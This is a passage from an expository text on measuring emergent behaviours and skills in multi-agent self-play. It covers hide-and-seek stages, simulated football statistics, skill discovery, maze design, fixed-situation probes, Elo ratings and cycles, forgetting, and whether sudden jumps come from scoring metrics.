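| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers rode on top of a box to the shelter | Box movement in play |
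| Surf defence | After 380 million | Hiders locked all the boxes before building | Boxes locked in preparation |

Box surfing works because a quirk of the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. A seeker that stands on a box and holds on to it can therefore make the box slide. The seekers took a box to the edge of the play area, where the hiders had left the locked ramps, used a ramp to climb onto it and slid over to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI, the AI company behind the study, writes that the team had not known that the environment supported some of these strategies.

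To follow the stages, the researchers recorded the greatest distance any box or ramp moved, separately for the preparation period and the rest of the game. They also counted how many objects of each type were locked at the end of each period. These measurements show some of the stages. When the hiders learned to build shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved more during play. The hiders locked more boxes when they learned surf defence.

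Box surfing only slightly increased box movement during play. Box movement would also increase if seekers dragged boxes around for no purpose or hiders carried them as shields, so someone had to watch the agents to identify surfing. It is easy to write a better condition afterwards, such as requiring that a seeker be off the ground, on top of a box it is holding, while the box travels at least two metres. Writing that condition in advance would have required knowing that the simulator allowed surfing.

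The stage labels also describe strategies, and the same strategy can involve quite different behaviours. Baker and colleagues ran a simpler version of the game with one room, two boxes and a ramp that the agents could not lock. Ramp defence appeared there too, but the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors with the boxes, so a count of locked ramps would have stayed at zero.

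In another variant, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. They pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. Any statistic designed to detect such a fort would have missed this solution.

The dates of the stages are less precise than the table may suggest. Baker and colleagues put ramp defence at about 110 million episodes in their account of the stages, but elsewhere in the paper they report that the standard model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach it. The two figures may come from different runs or from different judgements about when the stage began. A reader can't tell which, because the stages are defined in words, without a stated condition and threshold.

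The curves come from three seeds. If all three runs went through every stage, that would be good evidence that the order is not due to chance, but we would still know little about how often a run gets stuck. With three successes out of three, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, by the same kind of 95% bound as before.

Whether later stages appeared depended on the scale of training. The standard batch, the experience the learner uses for one update, contained 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps. Halving it made little difference to the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training did not reach it. Baker and colleagues write that these runs never converged, while in OpenAI's account they did not reach the stage in the allotted number of episodes. The second wording is safer, because a run of limited length can't show that a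 stage would never have appeared.

Fewer stages also appeared when the researchers made the game less varied. As long as the walls and rooms were random, all six stages emerged, even when every game had one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, four stages emerged when team sizes varied and two when each team had a single agent. In some of the two-stage versions, the hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields. Baker and colleagues interpret this as evidence that randomness helps skills emerge. However, removing the walls also removes hiding places and building material, so these versions do not isolate the effect of randomness.

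### What the reward leaves out

Baker and colleagues explain that tracking the reward is not enough, because if the hiders and the seekers improve equally, the average reward stays flat, just as it does if neither side learns anything. Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players by their results, can show that a policy has become better at beating earlier versions, but not whether it wins because of a new skill or because it has become faster at an old one.

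Even a successful new skill may not raise its team's reward. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence, probably, Baker and colleagues think, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Suppose a third of games have three hiders, who gain 30 points a game by locking the boxes, while the seekers' better surfing lowers the smaller teams' reward by 20 points a game in the rest. The average reward then falls by about 3 points, even though the defence works whenever the team is large enough.

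During preparation, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This supports the claim that larger teams divide the work, although three hiders locked far fewer than three times as many boxes as one.

Object statistics can also miss differences between behaviours. The greatest distance a box moves doesn't show its direction, so it doesn't distinguish moving the box to a shelter from moving it to a ramp. Baker and colleagues also expect good statistics to become difficult and expensive to design as environments grow. Even so, the six stages remain a common reference for newer systems, including the pretrained agent in *AgentGarten* (2026).

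### Borrowing statistics from sport

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used existing football statistics to track how teamwork developed. Its simulated matches were between teams of two humanoid players, each with 56 controllable joint movements. The training was not unsupervised. The players first learned to imitate recordings of human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting. In matches, they were rewarded for scoring, for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. None of these rewards was for passing or spreading out, so those behaviours had to come from the pressure to win.

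Liu and colleagues counted two touches in a row by teammates as a pass, unless a goal came between the touches. The table shows some of their statistics after 80 billion steps of training, which took about six weeks.

| Statistic | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass frequency | Share of all touches that are passes of at least 5 metres | 6% |
| Pass range | Share of passes that travel at least 10 metres | About 40% |
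| Division of labour | Share of steps on which exactly one member of the team is within 2 metres of the ball | Over 85% |

Division of labour fell in the first 24 hours or so of training, because both teammates ran after the ball and got in each other's way. It then rose as one player went for the ball and the other often moved upfield. Liu and colleagues collected all these numbers in matches against the same 13 opponents, which took no part in the training, so counts from different weeks are comparable.

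The results can depend heavily on the threshold used to define a skill. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, used much simpler player bodies and counted both passes of any length and passes over 10 metres. The count of all passes stayed flat throughout training, while the count of passes over 10 metres increased dramatically. A researcher who had only the count of all passes would have concluded that passing never developed.

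A precise definition can still include the wrong behaviour. A ball that bounces off one player and hits a teammate is a pass by this definition. A player lying on the ground far from the ball raises the division-of-labour score as much as one running into space.

Liu and colleagues therefore added a test in which every checkpoint faced the same kind of situation. The player with the ball started deep in its own half, with two defenders in the centre and a teammate on the left or right wing, and the researchers recorded whether the ball went towards the teammate's side. The teammate was equally likely to be on either wing, so a player that picked a side at random would score about 50%. The players scored below 50% early in training and 60% by the end. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and other measurements that the players understand the benefit of kicking towards a teammate. The score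 did improve, but 60% would not count as a skill under any demanding threshold.

Another of their measures doesn't need a list of behaviours. The researchers moved one object, such as the ball or a teammate, to a random place and calculated how much the player's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, the ball had less than 5 times the effect of the teammate and 10 times that of an opponent. The players had become more sensitive to one another, but the measure doesn't show what they did in response or whether it helped.

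### Skills as hidden codes

Sports statistics require somebody to decide in advance which behaviours to count. Automatic skill discovery avoids this by giving the policy an extra input, a hidden code, and training it to behave differently for each code. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) defines a skill as the policy with its code fixed at one value. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from the agent's behaviour, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is good.

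The quantity behind this reward is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the code *Z* from the state *S*. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) writes it as

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

Here *H*(*Z*) is the observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing the state, and *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With five equally likely codes, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If each code leads to states that no other code reaches, the state identifies the code and the mutual information is 2.32 bits. If all five lead to the same behaviour, the mutual information is zero. If one code stands out and the other four look alike, 2 bits of uncertainty remain in 80% of cases, so the mutual information is 2.32 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.72 bits.

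An exact calculation would require averaging over all states, so the discriminator supplies an estimate. If it gives the true code a probability *q*, the agent's reward is log *q*. Some versions add log *N*, where *N* is the number of codes. As *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains, the reward is then zero when the discriminator gives every code the same probability, and log *N* when it gives the true code a probability of 1.

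This way of counting skills is less objective than it sounds, because the designer chooses the number of codes and the codes may differ in trivial ways. An agent could earn the full reward by holding one leg at five slightly different angles. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this objection themselves in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*. They regard mutual information as a way of assigning behaviours to codes, and argue that something else must determine which behaviours are worth having.

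The agent learns skills by competing against recent or older checkpoints of itself. A high-level policy picks one of five or six codes every ten steps, and a low-level policy turns the code into movement. Both policies are rewarded for doing well in the game, and the low-level policy is also rewarded for making its code recognisable. The low-level policy receives information only about the agent's own body, not the opponent, which should help each code keep the same meaning whatever the opponent does. The four games are sumo wrestling and fencing between four-legged robots, air hockey between robot arms, and boxing between humanoids.

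In boxing, the codes included walking, punching and raising the arms like a guard. Rho and colleagues write that such skills emerge because they help the agent win, without anybody specifying them. This is only partly true of movements that the rewards favoured. The boxers were rewarded for damaging the opponent, getting closer and facing the right way, and the sumo wrestlers for pushing the opponent towards the edge. The guard fits this description better, since no reward term includes arm position.

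Counting codes also misses behaviour that arises from switching between them. In air hockey, each code moved the arm to one part of the table and held it there, so the arm hit the puck only when the code changed quickly. In boxing, switching from one code to another made the humanoid lean back to avoid a punch, and switching back made it throw a strong punch forward.

To check whether the codes differed in a way people would recognise, Rho and colleagues had a vision-language model caption a video clip of each code, then measured how much the captions differed in meaning. Their method scored about twice as high as the best alternative for the four-legged robot and the humanoid, and 28% higher for the arm. These scores depend on what the captions describe. For the arm, they asked the model only which region of the table the arm moved over, so the score could not reflect differences in how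 it moved. Each caption also came from a single five-second clip, which can identify a behaviour but not show that the agent produces it reliably.

Human players provided a better test of reliability. Five people, two of them authors of the paper, chose the codes in place of the high-level policy. After at most five minutes of practice, they steered the robots through mazes and pushed a cube to a target, with an average success rate of at least 84% in each task. They could hardly have done this if the same code had produced a different behaviour each time.

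### Measuring the problems instead of the behaviour

Another approach is to measure how difficult a problem the agent can solve, without describing how it solves it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) does this with PAIRED. An adversary policy builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles, and two other policies, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. Their task is to reach the goal, but the contest among the policies produces the sequence of mazes.

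The adversary's reward is called regret. In practice, it is the antagonist's best score in the maze minus the protagonist's average score. If the antagonist's best run scores 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.4, the adversary gets 0.5. The adversary gets nothing for an impossible maze, where both score zero, or for a maze that both solve equally well. When faster solutions score higher, the antagonist scores highest in easy mazes, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot solve. Alice's reward had a similar effect on the tasks she set for Bob.

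Dennis and colleagues tracked the number of obstacles in each maze, the distance to the goal and the length of the shortest route. They used the shortest route length in mazes the agent had solved to measure how complex its behaviour had become. Across five seeds, this length kept growing with PAIRED, but it did not grow in the same way when obstacles were placed at random or when an adversary was rewarded only for making the agent fail.

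A long route is not necessarily a difficult one. A winding corridor without branches may take 40 steps and require no choices, while a short maze full of dead ends may require exploration and memory. The measure also does not distinguish an agent that follows the wall on its left from one that remembers where it has been. Dennis and colleagues tuned the training settings for this comparison to make the solved routes as long as possible, and did so in the same way for every method.

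A more serious problem is that an agent can only solve the mazes it is given. Random placement rarely produces long routes, so an agent trained that way would score low on this measure even if it could solve much harder mazes. To compare the agents fairly, Dennis and colleagues put them all into the same new mazes without further training. In the two hardest, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes never did. The PAIRED agents had learned more than the others, but they still failed most trials in both mazes.

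## Telling a change in the agent from a change in its opponents

Dennis and colleagues had to give all their maze agents the same mazes to compare them fairly. Counts of behaviour in a contest need similar care, because an agent's opponents partly determine which situations it meets. If hiders build more shelters this week than last, they may have learned to build, or the seekers may be coming close more often.

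The frequency of a behaviour is a sum over situations:

$$f=\sum_s d(s)\,p(b\mid s)$$

Here *f* is the share of episodes that contain the behaviour *b*, *d*(*s*) is the share of episodes in which situation *s* arises, and *p*(*b* | *s*) is the probability that the agent produces *b* in that situation. Learning changes *p*, but a change in the opponents can raise or lower *f* by changing *d*, even if *p* stays the same.

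Suppose an agent builds a shelter with probability 0.5 when a seeker is near and 0.1 otherwise. If a seeker is near in 20% of episodes, the agent builds in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% of them. If the seekers improve and get near in 80% of episodes, the agent builds in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of them, even though its probability of building in each situation hasn't changed.

The rate of building can also fall even as the agent learns to respond to seekers much more reliably. Suppose the agent then learns to build with probability 0.8 when a seeker is near, while the seekers go back to getting near in only 20% of episodes. Building falls from 42% to 24%.

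When the agent and its opponents change together, there may be no single correct way to determine how much of a change in behaviour is due to each. The table shows how often the agent builds under each combination of agent and opponents.

| | Old policy (0.5 when near) | New policy (0.8 when near) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker near in 20% of episodes | 18% | 24% |
| Seeker near in 80% of episodes | 42% | 66% |

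Building rises by 48 percentage points, from 18% with the old policy and old seekers to 66% with the new policy and new seekers. If we change the seekers first, the seekers and the policy each account for 24 points. If we change the policy first, the policy accounts for 6 points and the seekers for 42. Training produces only the 18% and 66% figures. To get the rates for the other two combinations, researchers have to run the old policy's checkpoint against the new seekers and the new policy's checkpoint against the old seekers.

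In real games, the agent also affects *d*, since a hider that builds early may keep seekers away for the rest of the episode. And *p* depends on how finely the researcher divides up situations. If "near" means within five metres, and seekers later in training usually come within one metre, then the probability of building when a seeker is "near" can rise without the hider learning anything.

### The same situation for every checkpoint

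A fixed-situation probe puts different checkpoints into the same situation, which removes *d* from the comparison. Liu and colleagues did this for one kind of football situation, with the ball carrier deep in its own half. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) used such probes much more widely, on agents that learned simulated badminton by self-play. Each episode is one rally, and the agents are rewarded only for its outcome.

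When receiving, an agent chooses one of up to 20 points at which to intercept the shuttle. When hitting, it chooses the direction, angle and speed of its shot, and then one of 25 court positions to move to while the opponent replies. This move is called recovery.

Ding fixed the point of contact and the opponent's position, then sampled shots from checkpoints across training. Since every checkpoint received the same input, any difference beyond sampling noise had to come from a change in the policy. The shots changed in different ways in different situations, so the agents had not simply learned to hit harder or deeper everywhere. The policy also adjusted to the opponent, favouring fast, deep shots when the opponent was out of position and giving more probability to softer, shorter ones when the opponent was already waiting at the back.

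To study recovery, Ding also held the shot and the opponent's likely reply constant. The agents did not always return to the centre of the court. After a short shot, for example, they learned to move towards the net, where they could cover an immediate reply.

These examples could be unrepresentative, so Ding also averaged over 27 fixed contacts and 81 fixed combinations of shot and reply. One measure was the effective number of options, exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the agent's choices. An agent that always makes the same choice scores 1, and one that splits its choices evenly between two options scores 2. The number stayed near 1.3 for shots but rose from about 1.69 to 2.15 for recovery positions.

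Another measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, was used to compare each checkpoint's choices with those of the first. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. By the end it was about 0.17 for shots and 0.48 for recovery, so recovery had changed much more. The first checkpoint is an uncertain baseline, though, because its effective number of positions was 1.69, while a policy choosing at random among 25 positions would have one close to 25. Perhaps the first checkpoint was not choosing at random, or perhaps each probe drew only a few samples.

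The averages also give every situation the same weight, so a large change in a rare situation counts as much as an equally large change in one that arises on every other shot of a rally. Probes measure *p* for the situations researchers chose, but researchers still need ordinary play to find out which of those situations matter.

A probe has to hold constant everything the policy receives as input, which in the door world includes the density model's parameters. If a researcher put two checkpoints at the same spot but let each keep its own density model, one might leave the door open because its model already assigned noise a high probability. A probe can also create situations that a checkpoint never reaches on its own, and failure there may be weak evidence of how it normally plays.

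### Replacing one part of the behaviour

Probes show that a behaviour has changed but not whether the change helps the agent win. To test this, Ding kept each checkpoint's shot policy and replaced its recovery choices with the available position nearest the centre. Both versions then played the same pool of opponents. At the end of training, the agents with learned recovery averaged a rating of about 1683 over five seeds, and those sent to the centre averaged about 1429.

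On the rating scale explained below, a gap of 254 points means the stronger player should win about 81% of rallies. In direct matches between the two versions, learned recovery won 79% of 1,000 rallies, close to the expected share. When Ding changed the speed of the players, their reaction time or the drag on the shuttle, learned recovery still won between 74% and 81% of rallies.

Ding points out that the gap measures the total effect of the replacement. An agent sent to the centre after one shot may reach the next shuttle late, hit it from a worse position and give the opponent an easier reply. The 254-point gap therefore includes both the change in *p* for one decision and the change in *d* for everything that follows.

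The shots also developed alongside the learned recovery. An agent that had to return to the centre throughout training might learn shots that give it time to get there, and so lose by much less. The experiment is good evidence that these agents depend on their learned recovery, but it doesn't measure how much worse an agent would play if it had never learned it.

### Matches between checkpoints

In cross-play, researchers save checkpoints and have them play one another, including pairs that never met in training. The win rates go into a matrix with one row per checkpoint and one column per opponent. Ding used 30 opponents from one training run, saved 200,000 steps apart, and played 200 rallies for each cell. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always.

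If two checkpoints are evenly matched, the win rate measured over 200 rallies will fall outside 43% to 57% by chance about one time in 20, or in one or two cells in a row of 30. A single surprising cell is therefore weak evidence that an old checkpoint beats a new one, but a block of them is much stronger evidence because neighbouring checkpoints tend to play alike.

A rating reduces each checkpoint's results to one number. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that policy *i* beats policy *j* is

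$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{e^{\rho_i}+e^{\rho_j}}$$

where $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ are their ratings. A computer looks for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, on which one unit of $\rho$ is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. A gap of 50 points means an expected win rate of 57%, a gap of 100 points means 64%, and a gap of 400 points means 91%.

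Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A rating of 1683 in one study therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1200 in another. The sampling error in a single 200-rally cell is about 50 points. Ratings based on many cells are more precise, but Ding still puts little weight on small differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

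Ratings fail more seriously when the results form a cycle. Suppose checkpoint A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each checkpoint wins half of its games overall, so the best-fitting ratings are equal and predict a 50% win rate in every match. All three predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points, and nobody could detect the cycle from the ratings alone.

A researcher who compared only consecutive checkpoints would make the opposite mistake and see steady progress. If training moved from C to B to A, each new checkpoint would beat the previous one 70% of the time. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so A should be 294 points above C and beat it in about 84% of games, but A wins only 30%. If training then returned to C, that would also look like progress, because C beats A.

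Even a full matrix can miss a cycle if it leaves out one of the checkpoints in that cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, leaving out C makes A look better than B. The matrix can also miss a cycle that depends on a strategy no checkpoint in the pool uses.

### The Red Queen

Researchers who evolved simulated creatures met these problems in the 1990s. As in hide-and-seek, a flat score could mean that both sides were improving, that neither was, or that they were cycling through the same strategies. This is often called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of every generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations.

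Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, extended the test to include opponents from later generations. They evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots in a walled square arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast, but its sensors reached only three or four centimetres and did not cover every direction. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 steps; otherwise, the prey scored 1. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they had the best 20 of each 100 individuals produce the next generation, with random changes to their controllers.

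In ten simulated runs of 100 generations, Nolfi and Floreano found that the average performance of predators and prey against opponents from all generations did not rise. Continued improvement would have let late predators catch nearly all early prey and late prey escape nearly all early predators, but neither happened. Both populations kept returning to earlier strategies in a four-step cycle.

| Strategy | Beaten by | Why |
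|---|---|---|
| Prey stays still near a wall | Predator that chases | The prey often notices the predator too late |
| Predator chases | Prey that keeps moving fast | The prey is twice as fast |
| Prey keeps moving fast | Predator that waits | The prey comes within reach by itself |
| Predator waits | Prey that stays still | The two never meet |

In the best run, the prey began moving fast at generation 21, stopped after 15 generations, and started again at generations 58 and 98. Somebody who ended the run at generation 30 would have reported that the prey had learned to move fast, but by generation 50 the behaviour had disappeared. A graph of how often the prey moved fast would have shown three rises, and only the first could have been a new discovery.

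Nolfi and Floreano then tried a remedy called the Hall of Fame, in which each individual faces ten opponents drawn from all earlier generations instead of from only the last ten. Performance now rose steadily. The robots used the same kinds of strategies as before, but they kept them for longer and refined them.

Adding a Hall of Fame did not always produce better robots. When the researchers gave the prey a wide-angle camera, both sides improved for many generations even without a Hall of Fame. Adding one further raised the robots' scores against past and future opponents from their own run. Yet when robots from the two kinds of training met, those trained without the Hall of Fame tended to do better, though the results varied a lot between runs. Scores against opponents from the same run were therefore misleading about which training was better.

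Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against earlier ones as well, and global progress means doing better against opponents the agent has never met. Testing against ancestors can establish only historical progress. Testing for global progress requires opponents from elsewhere, such as a run with a different seed. They write that the most common outcome in earlier experiments of this kind was a cycle.

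### How much of a game is cyclic

In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Self-play relies on this, because a policy that has learned to beat the latest version of itself is assumed to have become stronger in general. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every two-player game in which both sides have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss can be written as the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The result in the transitive part depends only on the difference between the players' ratings, while in the cyclic part each player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses against others.

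Most games contain some of each. Suppose A beats B in 70% of matches, B beats C in 70%, and A and C are even. The best-fitting ratings put A 47 points above B and B 47 above C.

| Match | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 57% |
| B against C | 70% | 57% |
| A against C | 50% | 63% |

The ratings correctly rank A best and C worst, but their prediction errors form a cycle. A does 13 percentage points better than predicted against B, B does 13 points better against C, and C does 13 points better against A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes an extension of Elo that gives each player extra numbers to describe this cyclic part of the results, so that the predictions can include it.

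Elo can mispredict win rates even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive but not additive, so adding up rating gaps does not give the right win rates. If A beats B in 70% of games and B beats C in 70%, Elo predicts that A will beat C in 84%. If A actually won 75%, the prediction would be wrong, but the ranking would still be A, then B, then C.

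Cycles may also be more common at some levels of skill than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Its height represents strength, and its width represents the amount of cycling among players of that strength. The top is widest in the middle because there are many more ways to be mediocre than to play perfectly or lose to everybody. They found this shape in nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in chess, whether strength was measured by ratings or by win rates.

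If this holds for agents in training, ratings should be least reliable in the middle of a run, when the agents no longer play at random but don't yet play well. New behaviours often appear in that period. However, for most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues used about 1,000 game-playing programs that searched ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose, rather than checkpoints from a training run.

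The best-known theoretical result in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" needs similar caution. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the one before. In the proof, the players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are playing, and then a list fixed in advance determines which of them loses on purpose. Such strategies exist, but an agent trained to win would be unlikely to use them.

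Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, a new strategy that beat the current population on average replaced the oldest one. Small populations cycled, while nearly all populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, reached the strongest strategies. This helps explain why many self-play systems keep a collection of old opponents, as the Hall of Fame does.

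Researchers can also use a collection of checkpoints to look for cycles. One method finds the mixture of checkpoints that no single checkpoint can beat on average. If the newest beats all the others, the mixture consists of the newest alone. In rock-paper-scissors, it contains a third of each. *JiangJun* (2023) applies this method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. After about 115,000 training steps with AlphaZero, a self-play method, the mixture was spread almost evenly over the checkpoints, so the latest had no clear advantage. With the paper's own training method, the latest checkpoint dominated. An even spread can also mean that the checkpoints are equally good at everything, so the matrix is worth checking too.

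### Forgetting

An agent can lose a skill when its opponents stop requiring it. The same network weights control the agent's actions in many situations, and training adjusts them to suit the situations that come up. If one situation stops occurring, updates from other situations can change what the agent would do there, and nothing corrects the change.

A hider that builds fewer shelters may have forgotten how, or it may still build one whenever a seeker comes near but seldom meet a seeker that does. To tell which, researchers could pair the hider from late in training with seekers from the earlier period. If it immediately starts building again, it had not forgotten how.

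This test is less useful for Control in the door world. Control shuts the door before Explore's turn in each episode, so it may have no information about which Explore it faces. If Control has stopped shutting the door, only the speed of relearning can show how much of the skill is left.

Ding designed the opponents in ShuttleArena partly to reduce forgetting. For the first 3 million steps, the agents mostly faced recent checkpoints, and their ratings levelled off towards the end of that period. Some runs then continued with the same setup, while others switched to a broader mix, in which 70% of opponents came from a wider range of past checkpoints and 10% followed hand-written rules. Across five seeds, ratings with the broader mix kept rising until about 5 or 6 million steps.

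This is consistent with agents forgetting how to beat old opponents when they face only recent ones, but also with the simpler explanation that varied opponents provide better practice. One could distinguish the two by testing every later checkpoint in situations that early opponents often created. If forgetting is the cause, responses that were once good would get worse under the narrow mix of opponents but not under the broad one.

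### When one side gets too far ahead

The two sides of a contest may also learn at different speeds. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to play tag. A single policy controlled both robots, and its input included the robot's role, pursuer or evader. The pursuer won by getting within half a metre of the evader, and a robot that fell over or left the arena received a penalty.

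Pursuing was much easier to learn than evading. After several hundred rounds the pursuer won consistently, and an evader that always gets caught receives little information about which of its movements were better. A researcher counting successful dodges would have seen fewer of them, even if the evader was no worse at dodging than before.

Hogg and colleagues solved this by changing how often the learner played each role. If evaders won fewer than half of the games in a round, the learner got more practice as an evader, and otherwise it got less. This kept the two roles much more evenly matched. It also changed *d*, because a policy that plays more episodes as the evader will dodge more often in total. Dodges should therefore be counted per episode played as the evader.

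With the roles balanced, the policy's Elo rating rose steeply for about 5,000 rounds of training, then stayed near 1200 until training ended after more than 40,000 rounds. The matrix of win rates, however, kept changing. Evaders saved between rounds 12,000 and 16,000 did better against earlier pursuers, a pursuer saved at about round 19,000 did better against earlier evaders, and evaders improved again after round 39,000. Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the two roles taking turns to gain the advantage.

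These changes could fail to show up in the rating partly because it combined both roles. A checkpoint that wins 70% of its games as pursuer and 30% as evader has the same average as one with the reverse record, although the two play very differently. Separate ratings for each role would have shown that difference.

The matrix doesn't show which movements were responsible. Hogg and colleagues report that the robots learned to lunge, dodge and dive, but they identified these by watching and did not measure agility. They also warn that some of the stranger movements may exploit faults in the simulator. All the results come from one seed, so another run might have different turning points or none.

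## Training phases and sudden onsets

Researchers often divide a training run into phases, each dominated by one set of behaviours. Baker and colleagues distinguished six in hide-and-seek, and Fickinger and colleagues distinguished three in the world with the door. Such descriptions usually claim that the behaviours appear in a certain order, that each appears abruptly, and that each causes the next. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and they need different evidence.

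| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The behaviours appear in a certain order | The onset of each behaviour in several separate runs, using stated thresholds |
| Each appears abruptly | A separate curve for each run, with frequent checkpoints and little smoothing |
| Each causes the next | Runs that prevent the earlier behaviour and change as little else as possible |

### Order

A behaviour's onset is the point in training at which its frequency first passes a stated threshold. Suppose behaviour A has an earlier onset than behaviour B in all five runs. If both orders were equally likely, all five runs would still show the same order one time in 16, so this is only moderate evidence of a fixed order.

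The choice of threshold can reverse the order of two behaviours' onsets. Suppose behaviour A rises steadily from 0 to 100% of episodes over 100 million steps, while behaviour B jumps from 0 to 100% at 50 million. With a threshold of 20%, A's onset is at 20 million steps, before B's. With a threshold of 80%, A's onset is at 80 million, after B's.

Some behaviours must appear in a certain order by definition. An agent that has shut itself in the dark room must have gone there, so locking can't pass a threshold before going to the dark room does. Similarly, seekers can't use a ramp to get into a shelter until hiders build shelters. But hiders could have locked the ramps before any seeker used one, so the fact that ramp defence came after ramp use is more informative.

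### How curves mislead

Averaging over runs can hide abrupt onsets. If five runs switch from never showing a behaviour to always showing it, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million steps respectively, the average rises by 20 percentage points every 10 million steps. With a little smoothing, this looks like slow learning over 40 million steps, although each run changed abruptly. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting each of their three seeds as a dotted line alongside the average.

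Smoothing can also hide a jump in a single run. A rolling average replaces each value with the mean of its neighbours, so a window of 40 checkpoints turns an instant jump into a climb 40 checkpoints long. Fickinger and colleagues smoothed their Atari curves with windows of 1 to 40 steps and list several window lengths for each game. If they smoothed different methods with different windows, as seems likely, a reader can't tell from the curves which method improved most suddenly. Infrequent checkpoints have the opposite effect, so a change that takes 20 million steps looks instantaneous when checkpoints are 50 million steps apart.

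Gradual improvement can also look sudden when a behaviour requires many correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each of ten steps right independently with probability *p* completes the behaviour with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

If an agent's accuracy rises steadily by 0.1 every 10 million steps, somebody watching recordings would still see almost no successes for the first 20 million steps, and then see the success rate rise from 3% to 35% over the next 20 million.

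Any behaviour that becomes common has an onset, even if it took the whole of training to develop, so an onset alone does not show that the behaviour emerged abruptly. A better measure is how long the behaviour takes to go from appearing in, say, 10% of episodes to 90%, compared with the time between one onset and the next.

### Does the metric create the jump?

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Their argument has roughly these steps:

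1. As models get larger, the probability they give to each correct token (a word or part of a word) rises smoothly.
2. Researchers often score whole answers, for example by exact match, which gives no credit unless every token is right. The score then behaves like *p*ⁿ for an answer of *n* tokens.
3. Researchers test only a few model sizes, and *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that a curve like *p*ⁿ seems to jump when there are few points on it.
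4. A graph can therefore show a jump even though nothing in the models changed abruptly.
5. If this is the explanation, a score that gives partial credit should produce a smooth curve. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results in this way, most of the curves were smooth.

The argument was about model size, but it applies just as well to checkpoints from one training run. A jump in exact-match score is weak evidence that the model itself changed abruptly. The argument doesn't rule out abrupt changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

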